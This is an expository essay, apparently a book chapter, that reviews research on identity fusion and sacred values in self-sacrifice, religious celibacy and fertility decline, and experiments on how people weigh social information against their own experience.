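Whitehouse attributes self-sacrifice to identity fusion, a gut feeling of oneness with a group. The psychologist William Swann and his colleagues set out the theory in *When group membership gets personal* (2012). To measure fusion, researchers often show people pairs of circles that overlap by different amounts, with a small circle for "me" and a large one for the group, and ask which pair fits best. Unlike Durkheim's altruistic suicides, fused people keep a strong sense of themselves. They take an attack on the group as a personal attack.

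Whitehouse proposes that people become fused either by going through life-changing experiences together or by believing they share ancestry. In one experiment, 198 people imagined meeting a stranger, a long-lost sibling, or someone who had been through the same formative experience as them. They felt more fused with the sibling than with the stranger, and shared experience had an even stronger effect.

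This feeling may have evolved because people who suffered hardships together were usually relatives. If so, armies and initiation rites can produce it among strangers by putting them through ordeals and calling them brothers. The shared ordeals would be a false sign of kinship, like the one in minor marriage. People would then follow the norm of dying for the group in large part because they are innately ready to protect family.

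Evidence from real fighters is suggestive. Whitehouse and his colleagues interviewed 179 insurgents in Misrata during the Libyan uprising of 2011. Nearly all felt fused with both their families and their battalions, so the researchers asked them to choose between the two. The Conversation's *Libyan bands of brothers show how deeply humans bond in adversity* reports that 45% of frontline fighters chose their battalion over their family, compared with 28% of those in support roles behind the lines.

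Combat may have created the stronger bond, or people who already had it may have gone to the front. A survey of 380 American Vietnam veterans helps a little to separate these explanations, because soldiers had no control over where the army sent them. Those who had been through worse combat felt more fused with their fellow fighters. However, they were recalling the war decades later, and the sacrifices they said they would make were for other veterans in peacetime.

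*How identity fusion predicts extreme pro-group orientations* (2023) pooled 90 studies with 36,880 participants. Some of the team, led by Varmann and Kruse, had helped to develop identity fusion theory. Fusion correlated at 0.50 with extreme attitudes and intentions in support of a group, and at 0.49 with willingness to fight, die or make sacrifices for it. A correlation of 0.49 accounts for about 24% of the variation in that willingness between people.

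Ordinary identification with a group correlated with extremism at 0.37. Across all the studies, fusion correlated more strongly than identification only in published work, which suggests some selective publication. But fusion also had the stronger correlation in the 30 studies that measured both fusion and identification, with no clear difference between published and unpublished ones. Varmann and colleagues think the overall correlation between fusion and extremism is probably inflated, because most of the studies measured everything at a single time and something else could cause both.

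Nearly all of this research also measures what people say they would do. Someone filling in a questionnaire in Madrid risks nothing by agreeing that they would die for Spain. Studies of prisoners come a little closer to measuring behavior. Varmann and colleagues cite work in which imprisoned jihadists were more fused, and had made greater sacrifices, than Muslims imprisoned for crimes unrelated to terrorism.

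### Values people refuse to trade

The anthropologist Scott Atran thinks that an explanation based on fusion alone leaves out the cause people fight for. He defines a sacred value as one that people refuse to exchange for money or other material benefits. It can be religious, like holy law, or secular, like democracy. He uses the term "devoted actors" for people who hold such a value and are fused with a group that shares it. Atran, Sheikh and Gomez (2014) recall in *Devoted actors* that American soldiers in Vietnam called democracy "a joke" but thought their enemies fought bravely because they believed in something.

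In *The devoted actor's will to fight*, Gómez and Atran (2017) tested this on the front line against Islamic State in Iraq. Their team interviewed 56 Kurdish and Sunni Arab fighters who had been in an unusually fierce battle. Each fighter saw a small circle that stood for himself between two large circles, one for a group he was fused with and one for a value he held sacred. He had to drag the small circle to one of the large ones. Fifty-nine percent of the fighters chose a value over their family at least once. When 545 people in Spain did a similar task online, more than 77% chose family.

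The fighters also said which of five acts they would be willing to carry out for the value. Those who had put a value above their family accepted more of the acts. So did those who believed that their side had much greater spiritual strength, meaning conviction and courage, than Islamic State. Beliefs about manpower and weapons made no reliable difference.

To check whether the answers were more than talk, the researchers noted that about half of the fighters had been wounded in battle, and that these men accepted more of the acts. This is better evidence than a questionnaire alone, but who gets wounded depends partly on luck, and a wound may harden a person's views. Two of the five acts were killing civilians and torturing women and children, so a high score may partly reflect ruthlessness toward others rather than readiness to die.

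A value is also hard to separate from a group. The value that Peshmerga fighters named most often was "Kurdeity", a sense of Kurdish language, heritage and land. A man who puts Kurdeity above his family may be choosing a larger group over a smaller one. Whitehouse also objects that the measures of sacred values overlap with the measures of willingness to sacrifice for them. So these studies show that a cause matters to many fighters, but not that it can motivate them without a group.

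### Other explanations of suicide attacks

Dying might benefit a person's relatives enough to raise genetic fitness. The biologists' condition for this is:

relatedness × benefit to relatives > cost to the person who dies

Suppose a young man who dies for his group would otherwise have had four children. He is related to his brothers and sisters by one half, so kin selection would favour his sacrifice only if it let them raise more than eight extra children in total. Whitehouse cites Blackwell's (2008) argument that Palestinian attackers' fame improved their families' prospects. Orbell and Morikawa found little sign in the Japanese writings that the attackers wanted to help their families in this way. But a proper test would count the relatives' children, whatever the attackers' motives. A gain as large as eight seems unlikely in most cases.

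The criminologist Adam Lankford argues that many suicide terrorists are suicidal people who choose a method their group admires. On this view, the attacker has already stopped wanting to live, and the norm only affects how he dies. Lankford's critics say his data are too thin. Qirko thinks bombers are probably no more suicidal, on average, than anyone else. The disagreement is hard to settle because successful attackers can't be interviewed and failed ones may not tell the truth. Lankford may well be right about some individuals, but his theory fits the kamikaze poorly because officers decided who would fly.

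The political scientist Robert Pape argues that organizations use suicide attacks because they expect them to force concessions from stronger opponents. As Ward notes in *What do we know about suicide bombing*, Martha Crenshaw reviewed 13 books on the subject and asked separately why organizations think such attacks work, why communities support them and why individuals carry them out. Pape's argument is mainly about the first question. Ōnishi also had a strategic reason, since he saw no other way to get past American radar and reach the carriers, but that doesn't explain why a particular student got into the plane.

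Organizations can also force or deceive the people they send on suicide attacks. We can't infer what those attackers valued from their deaths, and outsiders often can't tell which attackers were forced or deceived.

### How few people do it

Whitehouse gives an estimate of 3,500 suicide attacks worldwide in thirty years, or fewer than 120 a year. Many more people express strong commitment to a cause. In *What Sustains Wars*, Atran (2025) reports that about a third of the residents his team sampled in two Moroccan neighborhoods with a history of jihadist recruitment scored as devoted actors, as did about a fifth of people in a representative survey of Gaza in 2025. A fifth of Gaza's adults would be around 200,000 people, more than fifty times the number of attacks in Whitehouse's estimate.

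Most of them never said they would carry out a suicide attack, and few would ever get the chance, since organizations choose whom to send. But the gap is so large that lack of opportunity probably doesn't explain all of it. Even where people admire martyrs, they are usually expected to honor the act, not to perform it. The Ramadan fast is very different, because most Muslims are expected to keep it and do.

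Far more people will accept a high risk of death, which leaves some hope of surviving, than certain death. Thousands joined the fighting in Libya knowing they might well be killed. By one calculation, only one in ten people survived the kind of act that earns a Victoria Cross, Britain's highest award for bravery.

People who go to a certain death act against the drive to survive, but the pilots' last nights suggest that the fear often remains. Loyalty to friends, shame, fear for relatives and the threat of being shot added greatly to the norm's effect on the kamikaze pilots. A cause alone may be enough for a few people, as in the simulations of norm internalization, but the evidence from Japan gives little reason to think that most of the pilots were among them.

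## Celibacy and small families against genetic fitness

Dying young for a cause, becoming a monk and stopping at one child all reduce the number of children a person is likely to have. Yet monasteries have lasted for many centuries, and small families are now normal in most of the world. If people learned how to live only from their parents, such choices would become rarer every generation, because the people who made them would have fewer children to teach.

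### How a trait that lowers births can spread

Boyd and Richerson devote a chapter of their 1985 book to this problem. Children also learn from teachers, priests and employers, and people with few or no children may find it easier to take on those roles. Colleran points out that only one person can be a company's chief executive, while most people can become parents.

A simple formula describes this. Suppose a proportion *p* of adults hold a value that leads them to have fewer children, such as putting study first. Let *s* be the reduction in births, so *s* = 0.2 means these adults have 20% fewer children than others. Let *t* be their advantage in reaching influential positions, so *t* = 0.1 means they are 10% more likely than others to reach one. Let *A* be the weight that young people give to teachers, priests and other non-parents, leaving 1 − *A* for parents.

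Among the people the young learn from as parents, the value is rarer than *p* by about *p*(1 − *p*)*s*. Among teachers and priests it is more common than *p* by about *p*(1 − *p*)*t*. Weighting the two gives the change over one generation:

change in *p* ≈ *p*(1 − *p*)[*A*·*t* − (1 − *A*)·*s*]

The approximation is good when *s* and *t* are small. The value spreads if the bracket is positive, which requires *A* to be greater than *s* ÷ (*s* + *t*). With *s* = 0.2 and *t* = 0.1, non-parents need more than two thirds of the influence for the value to spread.

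A value that lowers births can spread through learning from non-parents only if the people who hold it are overrepresented among those whom the young copy. *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation* models a child who copies either its parent or an adult chosen at random. Random adults are no more likely than anyone else to hold the value, so *t* is zero and the value still dies out, though more slowly than if children copied only their parents.

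For complete celibacy, *s* is 1, so if parents and non-parents have equal influence, people willing to be celibate must be more than twice as likely as others to reach influential positions. A church that admits only celibates to the priesthood could easily meet that condition. Some researchers think that giving up sex makes clergy more persuasive, because others take it as proof that the clergy's belief is sincere.

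The Shakers, a Christian sect that came to America from England in 1774, required all members to be celibate. They had no children of their own to teach, so they depended on converts and on orphans they took in. They reached several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century, but then recruits became scarce, and only a few Shakers remain. Catholic and Buddhist monasteries, by contrast, can recruit from lay families who share their religion and have children.

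### Monks and their brothers

Those lay families might even benefit from having a celibate son. *Religious celibacy brings inclusive fitness benefits* (Micheletti, Ge and colleagues, 2022) investigated this among Amdo Tibetans, who farm and herd yaks and sheep in western China. Until recently, parents there often sent a son to the monastery when he was between seven and ten, though seldom their firstborn. Monks don't inherit, so their brothers have less competition for the family's wealth.

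The 530 households in the survey had 268 living monks. Men with a monk brother had 1.75 times as many children as men whose brothers weren't monks, and about as many as men with no brothers. Monks' sisters had no clear advantage. Men with a monk son had 1.15 times as many grandchildren as men without one.

von Pein, Harper and Zietsch (2023), in *No evidence that religious celibacy confers inclusive fitness benefits*, raised two strong objections. First, if a family has two sons and one becomes a monk, the other needs twice as many children to make up for it, and 1.75 is less than two. Second, the comparison of grandfathers included men with only one son or none. Such men could hardly have sent a son to the monastery, and they may have had fewer grandchildren for other reasons.

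Micheletti, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Studying human culture with small datasets and evolutionary models*, replied with new comparisons. Among 236 men with at least two sons, those with a monk son had about 1.14 times as many grandchildren, but the plausible range was 0.86 to 1.51, so the data fit a moderate loss as well as a gain. Firstborn men with just one younger brother had 1.59 times as many children if that brother was a monk.

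They also argued that the lay son doesn't need to have twice as many children, because younger brothers have fewer anyway. Among men with brothers who weren't monks themselves, firstborns had 1.08 children on average and younger brothers 0.45. These averages allow a rough comparison of families with two sons:

both sons lay: 1.08 + 0.45 = 1.53 grandchildren

younger son a monk: 1.59 × 1.08 ≈ 1.72 grandchildren

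The family with a monk comes out slightly ahead. But the youngest men in the sample were about 17 when surveyed, so many younger brothers probably hadn't finished having children, or even started. If they eventually average more than 0.64 children each while the other figures stay the same, the advantage disappears.

Micheletti and colleagues add that their theory doesn't require monks' fathers to have more grandchildren. If families already send the ideal number of sons to the monastery, sending one more should make no difference. That is fair, but it means only a clear loss would count against the theory, and 236 men are too few to rule one out. Having a monk in the family probably reduces the number of descendants by less than one would expect, but the evidence that it increases the number is weak.

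### Why parents and sons disagree

Even if the monk's celibacy gives his parents more grandchildren, it probably reduces his own genetic fitness. His parents are equally related to all their grandchildren, so for them an extra child of his brother's fully replaces a child he doesn't have. But the monk is related to his own children by one half and to his full brother's children by only one quarter, so he would need two extra nephews or nieces to replace each child. Suppose he would otherwise have had two children, and his brother has three more because of his absence. His parents end up with one more grandchild, but he would have needed four extra nephews or nieces to make up for the two children he didn't have.

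The mathematical model in the 2022 paper adds competition between men for a limited number of chances to reproduce. If a celibate man only stays out of that competition, selection never favors celibacy, because unrelated men also benefit from his absence. If he also helps his own brothers in particular, selection can favor a minority of celibates, and the minority is larger if parents decide who becomes celibate.

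As in minor marriage, the parents largely made the decision when a Tibetan boy was sent to become a monk. He gave up sex and children, and any genetic benefit went mainly to his parents and brothers. The claim that culture defeated fitness may therefore hold for the monk but not for the parents who sent him.

*Having a monk in the family and all-cause mortality* reports another possible benefit. Over seven years, older Tibetans with a monk in their household were less likely to die. However, healthier families may be more willing to spare a son, and people who live longer in old age don't necessarily leave more descendants.

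### Where celibacy is found

If parents use celibacy to limit competition between their children, it should be more common where children are expensive to marry off. Šaffa, Sherbaji and Mace (2026), in *Religious celibacy is linked to marriage and wealth transmission practices*, tested this prediction using descriptions of 352 societies, 51 of which had lifelong religious celibacy. Celibacy was less common where men could have several wives and probably more common where families passed on land.

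Among the societies with celibates, monks were more likely where the groom's family paid for the marriage, and nuns where the bride's family did. The estimated probability that the link runs in the predicted direction was 93% for monks but only 76% for nuns. Some individual cases fit well, such as early twentieth-century Mongolia, where grooms' families paid and up to 40% of men became monks. In the Korean province of Chungcheong, where daughters needed large dowries, there were three times as many nunneries as monasteries.

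A serious weakness of the survey, which Šaffa and colleagues acknowledge, is that it counted a society as having no celibacy if the ethnographers didn't mention any. The theory also fits some places poorly. Many African societies had expensive marriages but no monks, perhaps because land was plentiful. Catholic priests in nineteenth-century Ireland tended to come from larger, richer families that were more likely to own land, as the theory predicts, but priests in the United States today tend to come from larger, poorer ones.

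Religion also made a large difference, and Buddhist and Christian societies were especially likely to have celibates. Parents can send a son to a monastery only if their religion has monasteries. Plausibly, religious teaching made celibacy respectable, and families then used it more when they had too many heirs.

### Costs, child survival and contraception

Small families are far more common than celibacy. In 2024 the world's fertility rate was about 2.2 children per woman, down from about five in the early 1960s. South Korea's was 0.75. A population with low child mortality needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself, so at South Korea's rate 100 people would have about 36 children and 13 grandchildren.

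One explanation is that children have become more expensive. Skilled jobs require years of schooling, and *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* adds that children now do little work to help support themselves and that fewer relatives are around to help. Parents may therefore have fewer children and spend more on each. Better child survival also encourages this. *Population decline* (Aitken, 2024) notes that couples no longer need extra births to make up for children who die, and money spent on a child is less likely to be wasted.

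Some biologists have suggested that small families could increase genetic fitness in the long run, if a few well-educated children produce more descendants than many poor ones. Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson tested this in 2012 with records of about 14,000 people born in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929, and of their descendants up to 2009. People from small families did better at school and earned more, and the advantage lasted for generations. But they didn't have enough extra children to make up for having fewer siblings, so large families left more descendants. Colleran also found no evidence that the advantages of small families ever lead to more descendants.

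This is strong evidence against the idea that low fertility is good for fitness in modern societies. It doesn't refute the explanation based on costs, because parents can want their children to be well educated and comfortable without caring how many great-grandchildren they have.

Contraception makes it easier to have a small family, but it explains less convincingly why people want one. Couples in many countries reduced their fertility largely by withdrawal, before modern methods were available. In sub-Saharan Africa, contraceptive users often have more children than non-users, since people can also use contraception to space births. Modern contraceptives probably affect how reliably couples get the family size they want more than they affect what size couples want.

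### Whether people copy small families

Costs alone don't explain the decline in fertility, because places in Europe with similar economies often reduced their fertility at different times. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* reports that fertility patterns were more alike in areas that were close together or linguistically similar. In Belgium, for instance, birth rates fell earlier among French speakers than among Flemish speakers, even in neighboring districts with similar economies. This suggests that people got the idea of limiting births from those they could talk to, or whose books and newspapers they could read. But language borders can coincide with differences in religion, so the geographic pattern alone doesn't show that language was the reason.

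A 2012 study of Brazilian television provides a cleaner test. The economists Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea compared birth rates across areas that the Globo network reached in different years. In 115 of Globo's soap operas, 72% of the leading female characters under 50 had no children and 21% had one. Birth rates fell more where the signal had arrived, especially among poorer women.

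The soap operas reached different areas at different times, so a nationwide change is less likely to explain the result. But a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year fell by only about 5%, while Brazilian fertility fell by more than half over a few decades. Soap operas seem to have sped up a decline that had other causes. They also showed viewers an expensive way of life, so some women may have wanted fewer children because they wanted more of other things.

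Colleran, Jasienska and colleagues (2014), in *Community-level education accelerates the cultural evolution of fertility decline*, found a similar influence in 22 Polish communities where families were still large. As the average education in a community rose, its women converged on smaller families, and this average had more effect than a woman's own schooling. The level of economic modernization didn't explain this. A woman with little education may have been copying her better-educated neighbors, or she may have had an economic reason, having seen that her children would have to compete with theirs. Colleran warns that such group effects often fit both explanations.

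The transmission formula helps explain why schooling could matter so much. If *s* stays at 0.2 and *t* at 0.1, and non-parents have half the influence in a farming village (*A* = 0.5), the bracket is −0.05 and the preference for small families dies out. If schools and newspapers raise *A* to 0.75, the bracket becomes +0.025 and the preference spreads.

But with a bracket of 0.025, the preference would take about 88 generations, or over 2,000 years, to spread from 10% of people to 50%. Actual fertility declines have often taken only two or three generations. A value whose holders have fewer children but more often become teachers can't spread that fast unless its advantages are enormous, so adults must also be changing their minds.

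In one model that Colleran describes, people learn to use contraception from their peers, and the practice can spread even against strong natural selection if copying is common and people don't conform too closely to a norm of having large families. In another, fertility falls first in the most educated groups, and the decline then spreads to their less educated neighbors. Lesley Newson and her colleagues emphasize people moving away from their families. They think relatives encourage people to have children slightly more than friends and coworkers do, so the encouragement weakens after the move.

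These models mostly assume that high-status people already have fewer children, so they explain the spread of small families better than their origin. Rising costs and better child survival are the most likely reasons some people first wanted fewer children. Copying helps explain why neighboring groups changed at different times and why people with little schooling followed those with more schooling. Most demographers accept some combination of the two explanations.

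### Whether natural selection will bring large families back

If people who want many children pass that wish on through genes or upbringing, each generation should contain more of them. In 2016 the anthropologist Oskar Burger and the biologist John DeLong argued on these grounds that forecasters shouldn't assume low fertility is permanent.

Colleran describes two simulations by Martin Kolk and his colleagues that show what the argument depends on. Both began with 80% of people inclined toward small families. In the first, children reliably acquired their parents' preferences, and large families eventually took over. In the second, people could have several preferences that affected family size and could differ more from their parents. New ways of life that went with small families kept appearing, so low fertility could last.

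So it matters how closely children's family sizes follow their parents'. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* describes an early study of the British upper classes, in which the correlation between mothers' and daughters' family sizes ranged from 0.04 to 0.21. The correlation is still positive in most rich countries.

A simple example gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose half of all women have one child and half have three, so the average is two. Three quarters of the children then grow up in three-child families. If each extra child in the family they grow up in leads people to have 0.2 more children themselves, children from large families will have 2.2 on average and those from small families 1.8. The new average is:

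(0.75 × 2.2) + (0.25 × 1.8) = 2.1

Selection would add about a tenth of a child per generation. That could matter a lot over several centuries, but other changes can easily hide it. South Korea's fertility rate fell by about half a child between 2015 and 2023.

The link between parents' family size and their children's can also weaken. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* found that in France, after accounting for social and economic differences, the link was only half as strong for women born in the 1960s as for those born in the late 1920s. Most studies of other countries have found that it stayed stable or grew stronger.

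Religious groups with very large families could bring about a faster rebound. The Amish, an Old Order Anabaptist group in North America, number about 400,000 and double roughly every 20 years. At that rate they would exceed 300 million in just under two centuries. Not every child would need to stay, because a couple with six children still doubles its numbers in the group if two leave.

The Amish keep the formula's *A* low. Their children usually leave school after eighth grade, often have Amish teachers and see little television. That probably does more to keep their families large than any inherited desire for children. Keeping *A* low would become harder if they ran short of farmland and had to take more jobs outside the community. French-speaking Catholics in Quebec also had very large families for generations. The province's fertility rate then fell from about four children per woman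 in the late 1950s to about two by the early 1970s, as the Church lost its control over schools and daily life.

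## Personal experience against what others say and do

The formula for how small families spread treats the weight young people give to teachers and neighbors as a fixed number. Psychologists and economists have measured a similar weight in the laboratory. They give people their own evidence, show them what others chose or advised, and see which one people follow when the two conflict. These experiments don't involve hunger, fear or sexual desire, so they compare social learning with individual learning more cleanly than any study of a custom does.

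### Choosing between options with unknown payoffs

The most common setup is the bandit task, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. A participant chooses repeatedly between two or more options with unpredictable payouts, one of which pays more on average. Finding that option takes many tries, because it sometimes pays badly and the others sometimes pay well. The experimenter may also show the participant what other players chose.

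In *Applying evolutionary models to the laboratory study of social learning*, McElreath, Lubell and colleagues (2005) studied this conflict with a farming game. Players chose which of two crops to plant, and in some versions they could see what others had planted. Some players seemed to follow the majority, while others didn't.

Morgan, Rendell and colleagues (2011), in *The evolutionary basis of human social learning*, studied when people copy others by giving 255 people, mostly students, six tasks. In one, participants watched apples appear at two sites and chose the richer site. In others, they judged whether two drawings showed the same shape from different angles, or which of two tones was higher. Sometimes they answered, rated their confidence, saw the answers of up to 12 other people, and then answered again. At other times they could either see other people's answers or pay for their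 own evidence, such as hearing the tones again.

Participants copied more when they were unsure, when the question was hard, when their own evidence was expensive and when the other people agreed with each other. In three of the four experiments, they also copied more when the group was larger. All of this was sensible, because people who felt unsure were wrong more often, and large majorities are more reliable than small ones. For example, if five people each have a 60% chance of being right and answer independently, the majority will be right 68% of the time.

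But they still leaned toward their own judgment. A bare majority against them rarely changed their minds. They became disproportionately likely to switch only when they were unsure and a large group was strongly against them.

### How much advice people waste

Advice experiments put a number on this tendency. A participant guesses a quantity, sees another person's guess, and may then revise the first answer. The weight of the advice is how far the participant moves toward it:

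weight = (second guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

Suppose someone guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1850 and sees that another participant said 1890. Moving halfway, to 1870, would be a weight of 0.5. That is the best policy if neither person is likely to know more than the other, because their errors will often be in opposite directions and partly cancel. (The canal opened in 1869.)

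Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people give advice less weight than their own opinion, which they called egocentric discounting. They also found that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. *Developmental differences in social information use under uncertainty* (2025) reports an experiment with 132 people in which the average weight was 0.37. At that weight, the guess about the canal would move only to 1865.

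People seem to discount others' estimates more as they grow up. *Social influence in adolescence as a double-edged sword* (2022) reports that ten-year-olds gave about equal weight to their own estimates and someone else's, while twenty-year-olds gave the other person's estimate a weight of only about 0.2. In that task the other person's estimate always pointed in the right direction, so the adults made less use of helpful information than the children did.

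Morin, Jacquet and colleagues (2021), in *Social information use and social information waste*, reviewed experiments on adults from psychology, economics and the study of cultural evolution. They found 45 studies in which people used information from others too little and four in which they used it too much. In all 40 of the advice experiments they tabulated, the average weight people gave to advice was below 0.5 in at least one condition. They didn't count studies that could have detected underuse but never mentioned it, so the ratio of 45 to 4 may exaggerate how common underuse is. Even so, researchers in three separate fields found the effect without having predicted it.

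In one bandit experiment, 20 of 55 participants never looked at information about others' choices, although it was free and would have helped them. In another, 12 of 40 participants ignored the majority's choice, although they got no feedback of their own and had nothing else to go on.

The anthropologist Alex Mesoudi found something similar with a more complicated task, in which players design a virtual arrowhead and earn points from simulated hunts. In his 2011 version, a minority of players copied the best member of their group on more than half of their turns, and they did especially well. Most players copied much less. In later versions, players had to choose between testing their own design and seeing other people's. They usually tested their own, even though seeing other people's would have earned them more points.

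In real life, people have good reason to be cautious about copying others, who may want different things. A restaurant's most popular dish may not suit you. Witt, Toyokawa and colleagues (2024), in *Humans flexibly integrate social information despite interindividual differences in reward*, built such differences into their experiments. Groups of four searched grids of squares for high payoffs, with 14 clicks each. Every player had a different grid, but the grids were similar enough that an area that was good for one player was usually good for the others. Searching near another player's success, without copying it exactly, was therefore a good strategy.

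Players learned from other players' results but trusted them too little. Witt and colleagues modeled players as treating others' results like their own, but with extra noise. In simulations, the best amount of extra noise was about 3.3. The players who fit the model best behaved as if it were 12.6, and those who trusted others more earned more. When the researchers made the grids almost unrelated, the best-fitting model was one that ignored other players. So people adjust their trust to how relevant others' experience is, but they start with too little.

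### Why people discount others

One standard explanation, that people know the reasons for their own opinions but not for anyone else's, can't be complete. Morin and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers showed participants someone else's estimate and told them it was their own. Participants gave it too much weight, though they had never had any reasons for it. This result also counts against the idea that people simply stick to the first number they think of.

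Researchers have found that people in Japan, China and herding communities in the Andes discount others' information too, so Western individualism, which some have blamed, doesn't seem to explain it. *Risk perception is unlikely to drive underuse of social information* suggests that fear of taking a risk on others' information probably isn't the cause either.

One evolutionary explanation is that copying only works if somebody else is finding things out. When nearly everyone copies, people end up copying outdated behavior, and those who investigate for themselves do better. Some mixture of copiers and investigators should therefore evolve. But as Morin and colleagues point out, most people in these experiments would do better if they copied more. The theory explains why some people don't copy, but not why so many copy too little.

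No single explanation covers all the results. The false labels are the most informative evidence, because the estimate stays the same and only its supposed owner changes. People seem to trust an opinion more just because they think it is theirs.

People do not always discount others' judgments. *Neural correlates of Bayesian social belief updating in the medial prefrontal cortex* (2025) found that people who were unsure could give a confident peer's judgment more weight than their own. Participants who have to ask others for information, rather than being given it, also tend to ask for too much.

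People also learn from their own rewards whom to copy. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* (Schultner, Molleman and Lindström, 2025) reports six experiments in which 1,941 people changed how they copied others depending on how well copying had been rewarded. The paper's simulations suggest that familiar rules, such as copying the majority or the successful, could arise this way and don't have to be innate. If so, an adviser's influence depends partly on the listener's past experience, and following others does not always conflict with following experience.

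### False instructions that outlast the evidence

In the experiments described so far, personal experience had more influence than what others said or did. In other experiments, people stuck to what they were told even when their own results contradicted it.

In a 2009 experiment, Bradley Doll and colleagues had participants learn from feedback which symbols tended to win, but first told them falsely that a symbol that usually lost was a good choice. Many kept choosing it long after the feedback should have changed their minds. *The Role of Frontostriatal Systems in Instructed Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that electrical stimulation of the prefrontal cortex, a region that helps people follow rules and plans, made participants even slower to abandon false instructions.

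In *The Neural Basis of Following Advice* (Biele, Rieskamp and colleagues, 2011), people who had already played a game with four decks of cards recommended a deck to 21 newcomers, who then played the game. The newcomers chose the recommended deck 41.5% of the time and an equally good deck that nobody had recommended 21.5% of the time. The preference lasted for the whole experiment, although the newcomers had heard the advice only once, at the start.

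The learning rule that Schultz connects with dopamine helps show why this is surprising. In symbols, with *Q* for the predicted reward, *r* for the reward received and *α* for the learning rate, it is:

*Q* ← *Q* + *α*(*r* − *Q*)

Suppose an option pays 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise pays nothing, so it is really worth 0.4. Somebody says it is worth 0.8. The alternative is worth 0.5, and the learner knows this. With a learning rate of 0.1, a win on the first try raises *Q* from 0.8 to 0.82 and a loss lowers it to 0.72. On average, after *n* tries:

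*Q* = 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>

This falls below 0.5 after 14 tries. An average learner then switches to the better option, so the false claim does only temporary harm.

Now suppose the learner makes excuses for the option because of what they heard, and learns from losses at half the usual rate. A win, which happens 40% of the time, still moves *Q* up by 0.1 × (1 − *Q*). A loss moves it down by only 0.05 × *Q*. The two balance when:

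0.4 × 0.1 × (1 − *Q*) = 0.6 × 0.05 × *Q*

The solution is *Q* ≈ 0.57. On average the learner's estimate never drops below 0.5, so they have no reason to switch. This happens whenever they learn from losses less than two thirds as fast as from wins.

Biele and colleagues found evidence for a slightly different bias, in which people add a bonus to every result from the recommended option, good or bad. With a bonus of 0.15, the option in the example would eventually seem worth 0.55. The table shows the average estimate for each kind of learner.

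| Tries | Unbiased learner | Half rate for losses | Bonus of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 14 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| 30 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

These are averages, and a run of unlucky losses can still lead an individual to drop the worse option. Starting from 0.8, an unbiased learner will give up on it after five losses in a row, while one who learns from losses at half the rate needs ten.

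By the fiftieth try, the initial claim of 0.8 has almost no effect in any of the three columns. The biased learners stay wrong because of how they interpret each new result. Biele and colleagues compared these two effects of advice. A model in which advice only raised the starting estimate couldn't explain why the preference lasted, while models with a bonus for following the advice could. In brain scans, part of the reward system also responded more strongly to both wins and losses when the participant had followed the advice. Biele and colleagues conclude that following advice is rewarding in itself, though 21 people is a small sample for a claim about the brain.

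A bias like this can be useful. In their simulations, learners with the bonus usually earned more than learners with a raised starting estimate, because the bonus kept them with a good option through bad luck. They earned less only when the task was hard, the bonus was very large and the advice was as likely to be bad as good. In the real experiment, bad advice did less harm in the second half than in the first, so the newcomers were also learning from their own results, but only five of them had received bad advice.

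People underuse advice in some experiments and rely heavily on it in others, probably because feedback in a bandit task is ambiguous. A loss might mean that the option is bad or that the player was unlucky, and advice affects which of these the player believes. The advisers also differed. In Biele's experiment they had played the game and wanted to help, while in a typical advice experiment the other person knows no more than the participant. The order of events is a less likely explanation. Participants in advice experiments have usually committed to an answer before they see anyone else's, but Morgan and colleagues reversed the order for some participants in the apple task, and it made no difference.

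*Disentangling the contribution of individual and social learning processes in human advice-taking behavior* (2024) separates three reasons why someone might do what an adviser recommended. The person may have learned independently that the action works well, may trust this adviser because of past successes, or may tend to follow advice in general. Only the general tendency to follow advice would keep someone following a new adviser whose recommendations go against their own results.

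### What nobody tries, nobody learns

The learner in the example at least kept trying the option, whereas a false warning stops people from collecting the evidence that would correct it.

Suppose an option is really worth 0.6, the alternative is worth 0.5, and a child's family says that the first option is worth only 0.2. A child who believes them and always picks whatever seems best will never try the first option. The learning rule changes *Q* only when there is a reward to learn from, so the estimate stays at 0.2. A false warning can therefore last for life even in an unbiased learner, whereas false praise lasted 14 tries for the unbiased learner above.

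The organization theorists Jerker Denrell and James March analyzed this problem in 2001 and called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and would never again sit on a cold one. A person's own bad luck can have the same result as a warning. If someone starts out thinking the option is worth 0.55, a single loss lowers the estimate to 0.495, and they switch to the alternative. That happens on the first try 40% of the time, even though the option is the better one.

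The trap matters for deciding which influence prevailed. Someone who has obeyed a food taboo all their life has no experience of the food, so the taboo has prevented individual learning rather than overridden it. To show that a norm prevailed over experience, we would need people who had broken the rule, enjoyed the result and gone back to obeying.

When one mistake could be fatal, as with some of the sea creatures that are taboo in Fiji, people are better off heeding a warning than testing it.

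People escape the trap through curiosity, by accident or by watching somebody else break the rule, which is impossible if everyone obeys it. Watching helps most when they can see the outcome, as the players in Witt's experiments could. *Payoff selectivity drives collective intelligence during dynamic resource tracking in humans* (2026) also emphasizes information about outcomes in groups that search for changing rewards.

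### Agreeing in public

People sometimes go along with others without believing them. The psychologist Solomon Asch demonstrated this in the 1950s with a task so easy that people working alone hardly ever got it wrong. A participant sat in a group and said which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The rest of the group were working for Asch, and on certain rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. Participants gave that answer too in about a third of those rounds.

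Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Asch's experiment in Switzerland, with five confederates and one real participant in each group. Among their 210 participants the error rate was 33%, almost the same as Asch's. When correct answers earned money, it fell to 25%. They also had the confederates agree on answers to political questions, and participants conformed 38% of the time. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists a smaller replication in Bosnia and Herzegovina, in which 59% of 76 students conformed at least once. The students conformed more when the majority belonged to their own group.

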